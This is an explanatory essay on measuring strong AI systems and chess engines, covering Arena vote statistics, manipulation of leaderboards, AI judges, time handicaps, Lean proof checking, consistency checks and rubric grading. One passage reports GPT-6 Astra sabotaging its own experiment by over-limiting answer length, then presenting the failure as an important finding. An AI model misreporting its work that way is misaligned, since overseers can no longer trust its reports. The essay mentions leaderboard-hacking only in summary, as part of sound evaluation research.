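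This suggests that ties on Arena carry little information about which model is stronger. The gains are small, though, and may not apply to the leaderboard itself, because Arena fits all the votes together instead of updating ratings after each one.

The finding that ties are more common on easy prompts comes from 3,000 prompts that GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Voters were 1.37 times as likely to call a tie on the easiest prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models can give the same correct answer. At a typical tie rate of 35%, voters would call a tie on about 48% of the easiest prompts and still pick a winner on more than half.

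Tang and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that ties mostly don't mean equal ability because models with similar ratings tied hardly more often than others. In Davidson's model, ties are most common between equals, but the effect is small. If equal models tie on 35% of votes, models 200 points apart should still tie on 31.5%, a ratio of 0.90. In the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, Tang and colleagues found ratios between 0.89 and 0.96, so their result fits the usual interpretation of ties quite well.

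How ties are counted also affects rating gaps. If A wins 38% of votes, loses 32% and ties 30%, it leads by 21 points when a tie counts as half a win and by 30 when ties are excluded. A leaderboard that collects more of its votes from comparisons without a tie option may therefore show larger gaps, even if the models haven't changed.

### What guessing costs

Voters who can't see a difference might guess instead of calling a tie. Suppose A's answer is better on 60% of prompts and B's on the other 40%. Voters see which is better on a share q of prompts, regardless of which model that favours, and pick at random on the rest. A's expected score is then

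E = 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1/2 + 0.1q

Every vote has a winner, so the standard deviation of a single vote is about 0.5. A's lead reaches two standard errors when 0.1q = 2 × 0.5/√n, which gives

n = 100/q²

If voters call a tie whenever they can't see a difference, A's expected score stays the same. But only a share q of votes has a winner, so the variance falls from 1/4 to q/4, and the number of votes needed falls to 100/q.

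| Share of prompts where voters see the difference | A's expected score | Elo gap | Votes needed if the rest guess | Votes needed if the rest call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 35 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 7 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 0.7 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The rating gap is the same whether voters guess or call a tie when they see no difference, but guessing adds much more noise. Ties take time but don't make the result less certain, like the drawn games in the model of rare mistakes. When voters see a difference on one prompt in a hundred, a test with guessing needs a hundred times as many votes as one with ties.

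The table counts direct votes between A and B. On a leaderboard, where each model mostly faces other opponents, each of the two needs about twice as many votes. Confirming a 7-point lead would therefore take about 20,000 votes for each model if every vote has a winner, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262. Two models with 84,188 votes each, as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had, would still need to be about 3.4 points apart to confirm which is ahead. In this example, a gap of that size requires voters to see the difference on about 5% of prompts.

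More votes can overcome random guessing, but not a consistent bias. With q at 0.01, A leads by only a tenth of a percentage point, and that lead disappears if B's friendlier tone sways one guessing voter in 500. If it sways more, B takes a false lead, and additional votes make that lead look more certain.

Some evidence suggests that voters do guess. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these, although the answers were often almost the same. For all prompts, they picked a winner 72.5% of the time and otherwise voted for a tie or "both bad". Jung and colleagues consider many of the choices on greetings arbitrary. Some voters may have preferred a warmer greeting, and one way to check is to see whether the same models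 keep winning.

Arena has filtered out users with abnormal voting patterns since September 2025 to remove arbitrary votes. If half of all votes are guesses and a filter removes exactly those, the measured gap between two models roughly doubles while the number of votes halves. A clear result then takes half as many votes, counting the ones removed. But such a filter can't catch a careful voter who guesses only on prompts that are too hard to judge.

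Chen and colleagues' analysis of unchanged models suggests that guessing did not become more common in the first eight months of 2024. Current models are much stronger, so someone would need to repeat the analysis on recent votes.

### How few votes decide first place

When scores are close, a handful of votes can decide which model comes first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each vote affects the ratings, then removed or reversed the most influential votes until a different model came first.

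| Data | Votes | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text models | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, with AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena image-reading models | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, with human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes with the greatest effect. Changing 30 votes at random barely altered the overall order. It also took about 13 times as many changes, on average, to put a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the margins of error. A lead that three votes can reverse is too small to mean anything, as the margins of error already show.

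Reversing one win by the current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, would lower its score by about 695/4,262, or 0.16 points, so 43 reversals, or 1% of its votes, would erase its 7-point lead. One standard error in its results is about 33 votes, so the lead is not much larger than chance variation.

Margins of error don't account for deliberate manipulation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports, using data from Arena, that someone trying to promote a model could raise it by as many as 15 to 20 places. Several of the methods it describes work on any leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry ratings and lets the public choose prompts, cast votes or submit models. A surprising rise in rank therefore needs checking even when it is statistically significant.

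### What the votes measure well

Arena's votes are a good measure of what its users prefer. LMArena argues that the votes are high quality because people judge answers to their own questions, aren't paid and don't have to vote when they are unsure. If users can't tell two models apart in everyday conversation, they have little reason to pay for the more expensive one. By Arena's figures, the median task cost 5 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon and 1 cent with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46 points lower, at 1,481. With that gap, users would prefer the cheaper model's answer about 43% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

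This reasoning fails when users miss an error that matters, such as a wrong drug dose or a security flaw in a program. A developer choosing a model for that kind of work needs someone to check the answers against a fixed standard.

The results also depend on who uses the site. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. Users also asked 205 times, with small changes in wording, how many r's are in "strawberry". An overall score gives such prompts more weight than most people would want, so the score for a category close to the intended use is often a better guide.

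Arena has tried to make comparisons more informative by selecting difficult prompts. Its Hard category contains about a third of all prompts. In November 2025 it added an Expert category with only 5.5% of prompts, chosen for how specific they are and how much reasoning they require. Arena reports that Expert prompts separate models more sharply.

The expert category has only 5.5% of the votes, so its margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide as the full leaderboard's. It therefore distinguishes two models better only if the gap between them is more than 4.3 times as large on expert prompts. In the earlier example of easy prompts, the gap grew tenfold. But if models are only twice as far apart on expert prompts, the full leaderboard will separate them sooner.

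Some categories have far too few votes to rank models reliably. In December 2025, the top model in one category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) scored 1,503 ±47 from 179 votes, with a rank spread of 1st to 38th. Even a large specialist category doesn't guarantee clear gaps. Arena's category for software and IT services had 3.1 million votes in November 2026, and its top two models scored 1,549 and 1,548.

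Style adjustment addresses a different problem, that voters may reward presentation over content. When LMSYS introduced it in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B rose to third place on hard prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. If longer or better-organised answers really are more useful, the adjustment can remove credit that the model deserved. It also cannot recover a difference in content that voters never noticed.

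### Can AI judges do better?

Experts notice more than ordinary voters but are scarce, so researchers have tried using AI models as judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this on proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can quickly look up the right answer. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a judge scores a point for choosing the one that experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, these researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only pairs on which they reported strong confidence.

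Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 10 percentage points, so the model is very probably worse than the researchers but only barely distinguishable from chance. Some of its lead over chance may also be luck, because it was singled out for having the highest score.

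A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test gave both sides too little time. By the commenter's rough count, the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and Claude Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both scores, so the 60% from that set-up doesn't establish a limit on what the model can do.

The guessing model shows what such agreement rates would mean for a leaderboard. A judge who sees the right answer on a share q of comparisons and guesses on the rest is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2. Setting this equal to the agreement rate c gives q = 2c − 1. The next table applies this to two competitors, A and B, when the expert labels favour A in 60% of comparisons, a lead of 70 Elo points.

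| Judge | Agreement with labels | Equivalent q | Elo gap | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 77% | 0.54 | 38 | about 340 |
| Best AI model in August 2026 | 60% | 0.20 | 14 | 2,500 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

An AI judge at 60% needs about seven times as many verdicts as a human researcher. It could still be worth using because AI verdicts are much cheaper, but only if its mistakes are random. They may well not be, since a judge might consistently prefer a certain style or answers that resemble its own. A's expected score with this judge is 52%, so a bias of two percentage points toward B would cancel A's advantage.

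Researchers can correct for such a bias if people have judged some of the same comparisons. They use those comparisons to measure how far the AI judge is off, then adjust its verdicts on the rest. If the judge gives A a score of 52% overall, but people score A three percentage points higher than the judge does on the comparisons that both evaluated, the corrected score is 55%. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes this correction in a method that combines a small number of human labels with AI verdicts and still gives valid margins of error. The method can also treat a tie as a separate outcome.

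For two evenly matched competitors, even unlimited AI verdicts can reduce the number of human votes needed by a fraction of at most (2c − 1)², where c is the rate at which the AI judge agrees with people. This limit is 4% when c is 60%, 29% when it is 77% and 64% when it is 90%. An AI judge at the level of the TASTE result would therefore save almost no human votes if researchers had to correct for an unknown bias.

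Even a very accurate correction only estimates how people would have voted, so if people can't tell which of two answers is better, the corrected score will also be close to 50%. The same limit applies to TASTE, because a judge better than the researchers would lose a point whenever it was right and their label was wrong.

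## Measuring strength without an equal opponent or a human judge

When two competitors draw nearly every game, or when judges can't tell their answers apart, further comparisons reveal very little. Testers can instead handicap the stronger side until its mistakes show, or test each competitor without an opponent by checking its work against exact answers, rules of logic or a written standard.

### Handicapping the stronger side

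In a time-odds match, one engine gets less thinking time than the other. To compare two engines, a tester cuts the stronger one's time until it scores 50% and reports the ratio of the two times. The method requires only that the competitors play better with more time, and nobody has to judge the moves.

In 2021, testers at rebel13.nl, a computer-chess website, played each of the two strongest engines of the day against itself in time-odds matches. One copy averaged one second per move, and the other had two to 16 times as long. The matches used balanced openings. The Elo gaps below are calculated from the match scores.

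| Extra time | Stockfish 14's score | Elo gap | Komodo Dragon 2.5's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55.4% | 38 | 57.4% | 52 |
| 4 times | 59.9% | 70 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 8 times | 62.5% | 89 | 70.7% | 153 |
| 16 times | 66.8% | 122 | 74.4% | 185 |

When Stockfish 14 had 16 times as long as a copy of itself limited to one second, its wins exceeded its losses by 33.6% of all games. If chess is a draw with optimal play, the one-second copy must have made a losing mistake in at least a third of those games. Two one-second copies playing each other would have scored about 50% each, however many mistakes they made.

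Some people in the 1990s expected every game to be a draw once engines could look 14 half-moves ahead. Stockfish 14 looked almost 29 half-moves ahead on average, using a single processor core, and it still played better with more time.

### Why the time ratio outlasts the Elo gap

The same testers measured how much 11 engines gained from doubling the time per move. The table shows four of them, playing at eight seconds per move against 16. The last column is calculated from the scores and draw rates.

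| Engine | Approximate rating | Elo gain from doubling | Draw rate | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 112 | 44% | 3.5 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 64 | 69% | 3.8 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 54 | 76% | 4.4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 24 | 89% | 4.4 |

Doubling the time raised Stockfish 14's Elo only about a fifth as much as it raised Fruit's. But with either engine, the copy with more time won about four games for each one it lost. Extra time still prevented about the same share of mistakes, and the Elo gain shrank because there were fewer mistakes left to prevent. Stockfish 14's last figure is rough because it comes from only about 27 decisive games.

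The model of rare mistakes gives the same result. Suppose an engine's error rate halves whenever its time quadruples, and engine A errs half as often as engine B when they have equal time. A with a quarter of B's time is then exactly as good as B. This holds whether their error rates at equal time are 10% and 20% or 0.1% and 0.2%, although the Elo gap falls from 35 points to 0.35. More generally, if an engine's error rate is c/t^k, where t is its time and c and k are constants,

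time ratio = (B's c / A's c)^(1/k)

The time t doesn't appear in the answer, so the ratio is the same in fast and slow games.

Measuring the ratio still gets harder as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a tester accidentally gives A twice the time that would make the match level. Detecting this at two standard errors would take about 330 games if B errs in 20% of them, but about 40,000 if B errs in 0.2%. The tester can shorten both sides' time to produce more mistakes, but the ratio then describes fast play. It applies to slow play only if both engines benefit equally from extra time. Dragon gained more than Stockfish from each of the first few doublings of time, so their ratio would depend on the time limit.

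Stockfish's developers quoted a ratio of this kind when they released version 17. They said that someone upgrading from Stockfish 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The announcement includes no test of that figure, but other results make it plausible. Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 Elo points in one-minute games, about as much as Stockfish 14 gained from having four times as long. In ten-second games it led by 108 points, and Stockfish 14 would have needed between eight and 16 times as long to gain that much. This is only a rough check, because the time limits in the two sets of matches didn't correspond exactly.

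A time handicap fails when extra time doesn't fix a weakness. KataGo lost most of its games to the ring attacker even with very long searches, so there may be no practical time ratio that makes that match level. A handicap also fails when both competitors play perfectly even at the shortest time a tester can set, because every ratio then gives 50% and only their speed is left to measure.

Handicaps also work for AI systems that don't play board games. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. A tester could reduce the model's budget until it scored no better than a cheaper rival, then report the ratio of their costs.

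Testers can also make the task harder for everyone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. A better model could have gained at most two percentage points. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, another OpenAI model won 20%, and top human players win an estimated 85%, so there is much more room to measure improvement. The other models tested won almost no runs at that setting, so their results there don't show which of them is stronger. Comparing a wide range of models therefore requires several difficulty levels.

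### Exact answers in chess endgames

A tester can give an engine thousands of positions from a seven-piece endgame tablebase and count the moves that throw away a win or a draw. This test doesn't depend on an opponent's ability to punish mistakes, and a tablebase makes no errors, unlike an engine used as a grader.

The tester has to turn off the engine's access to tablebases. Otherwise the engine could look up the answers, and the test would measure the database instead of the engine. Stockfish can consult tablebases during a game, and since version 17 the winning line it displays from them continues to checkmate.

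An engine that makes no mistakes in 10,000 positions probably has an error rate below 0.03% on positions like them. This is weaker evidence of strength if the positions are random endgames, because many of those are so one-sided that almost any move preserves the game's outcome. Positions with only one correct move are a much better test.

The method can no longer measure improvement once engines play even the hardest endgames correctly. It may stop showing how well they play whole games long before then, because a player can play perfectly with seven pieces on the board and still make mistakes with 30.

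### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has no tablebase, but a computer can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The checker can be far weaker than whoever found the proof, so even a prover stronger than any mathematician can get an exact grade. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, and that people can export a proof and check it independently.

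Checking hundreds of new research papers by hand would take mathematicians a very long time, but a computer can check proofs written in Lean without understanding the subject. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

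A successful check proves only the statement in the code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, so anyone counting successes has to compare each paper with its code.

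The same issue arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's usual smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples needs a separate check.

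Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero makes this version false. Lean would reject any proof of it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because a prover could prove it immediately without solving the real problem.

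Long statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and understanding the theorem statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but warn that a careless rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

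Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through, so it is a good idea to use a second, independent checker.

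A collection of correct proofs doesn't show how often a prover succeeds. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. The blog post *1st August 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each, but not how many other problems the company tried without success. Ten solutions from ten attempts would be much stronger evidence of the prover's strength than ten from a thousand. To compare provers, a tester has to choose the problems in advance and count the failures.

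Fixed problem sets also stop measuring improvement once a model solves nearly every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Unsolved problems postpone this, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and a model may fail to prove a statement only because it is false. Pass-or-fail checking also gives no credit for a clearer proof or a more important theorem.

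### Looking for contradictions

For most questions, nobody has an exact answer or a proof. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look instead for sets of answers that can't all be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, although the tester doesn't know which.

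Their main test was on the chess engine Leela, which evaluates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They looked for four kinds of contradiction:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
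- Playing the move that Leela recommends shouldn't change the evaluation much either.

The rotation and reflection checks used 200,000 generated positions, and each of the other checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for it to play better than any human. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

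| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Small differences between evaluations that should match are common and mostly harmless. When two such evaluations differ by more than 0.5, at least one must be off by more than 0.25. That happened for about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected boards. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to zero after it played its own recommended move, which let White force checkmate. A novice could see that something was wrong without knowing the best move.

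More search reduced the contradictions slowly. Eight times as much search cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference, or about 31% to 47% per doubling. The assumption used above for time handicaps, that errors halve when time quadruples, implies a 29% reduction per doubling, so it may be slightly pessimistic. The comparison is loose because many contradictory evaluations wouldn't lose a game.

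Random sampling also missed many contradictions. At 1,600 search steps, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest disagreements. The measured contradiction rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester searches.

The same approach worked on language models. For some sporting records, GPT-4 predicted a worse record in a later year than in an earlier one, although a record can only stay the same or improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo, when making bail decisions, was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes. Both models are now old, so these results are examples of what the method can find, not estimates for current models.

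Consistency checks can prove that a competitor makes mistakes, but not that it is strong. A program that evaluated every chess position as exactly level would pass all four tests and be useless. Developers could also average Leela's evaluations of each position and its mirror image, which would remove every contradiction of that kind but leave many of the underlying errors. The checks can't detect errors that are consistent with one another. They are best for finding faults to investigate, and contradiction counts are a poor basis for ranking.

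### Grading against a fixed standard

Much of what people want from an AI assistant has no exact answer, but an experienced person can say what acceptable work looks like. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, used this kind of judgment to test models on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

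*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65% when graders scored their work against a rubric of requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee. All of the work would still have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was studying.

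In November, Hong tested newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Models with different abilities can get similar total scores. Lee gives an example from earlier versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. A gap on the index can also shrink as benchmark scores approach their maximum, while a demanding rubric still leaves room for the better model to score higher.

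The 17-point gap between the two models is less certain than it would be in a long match, because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the gap typically varied by 20 points from task to task, its standard error would be about 6 points, and 17 would be a clear lead. If it varied by 35 points, the standard error would be about 11, and the lead might be luck. Graders' mistakes add uncertainty.

Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. This doesn't contradict Epoch's result. A manager choosing a model should give most weight to the test that most resembles the intended work.

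The Remote Labor Index uses a simpler standard, based on real freelance projects that took people an average of 29 hours. Scale AI defines its main measure as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human standard. Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July result, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, so the test still separates strong models well.

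Once a model's work is as good as the human's on every project, a fixed standard can't show that another model is better. Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Even a model that passes every task might not be able to do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are too self-contained to show whether it could.

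All of this grading depends on people who can recognise a failure. A rubric makes this easier than voting does, because graders can take their time, run the code and check each requirement in turn. But graders who miss half of all failures would still halve the measured gap between two models, like the judge who caught only half of the errors in proofs. If a model's mistakes are too subtle for any available grader, the standard is limited in the same way as a leaderboard vote.

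### Choosing a method for three kinds of system

Suppose a developer wants to know how far a new chess engine is ahead of an old one in long games, when 96% of games between them end in draws even with a time handicap. The best choice is a time-odds match, in which the new engine gets less time. It scores 50.6% over 4,000 games with a quarter of the old engine's time, and 49.8% over another 4,000 with an eighth. Counted in doublings, the 50% point is three-quarters of the way between those handicaps, so the engines are level when the old one has about 6.7 times as much time as the new one. The margin of error is from about 5.4 to 8.3 times.

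The ratio doesn't show where the new engine still goes wrong. To find those errors, the developer can test it on difficult endgames from a tablebase and search for contradictory evaluations in other positions. Training an opponent to beat the engine is the best way to look for a blind spot like KataGo's. Having another engine grade the moves would add little, because no other engine is clearly stronger.

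For a theorem prover, checked proofs should be the main measure. Before either prover starts, the tester picks the problems, has experts review the Lean statements, and sets the same budget for both. Suppose prover A solves 200 of 500 problems and prover B solves 185, with 170 solved by both. A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 15. Counting only these 45 problems, as with decisive games, A's lead is 15/√45, or 2.2 standard errors. If the provers had worked on different sets of 500 problems, the same totals would be only about one standard error apart.

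If both provers solve nearly everything, the tester can reduce their budgets until each solves half the problems. A prover that does this with $50 per problem is four times as cost-effective as one that needs $200. This works until both can solve the whole list for almost no money, and then the tester needs harder problems.

Measuring a general assistant takes more than one method, because automatic tests can check some of its work, such as programs and calculations, but other work needs judgment. A company choosing between two assistants might collect 40 tasks from its own work, set the same budget for both, and have experts grade the results without knowing which assistant produced them. If the gap between the assistants' scores typically varies by 30 points from task to task, 40 tasks are enough to detect an average lead of about 10 points.

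The company should also test the graders. Suppose it plants 50 known errors in other work and the graders catch 40, or 80%. If they then find failures on 8% of one assistant's requirements and 16% of the other's, the true rates are probably closer to 10% and 20%. This correction is too small if the assistants' own errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which becomes more likely as the assistants come to know the subject better than the graders do.
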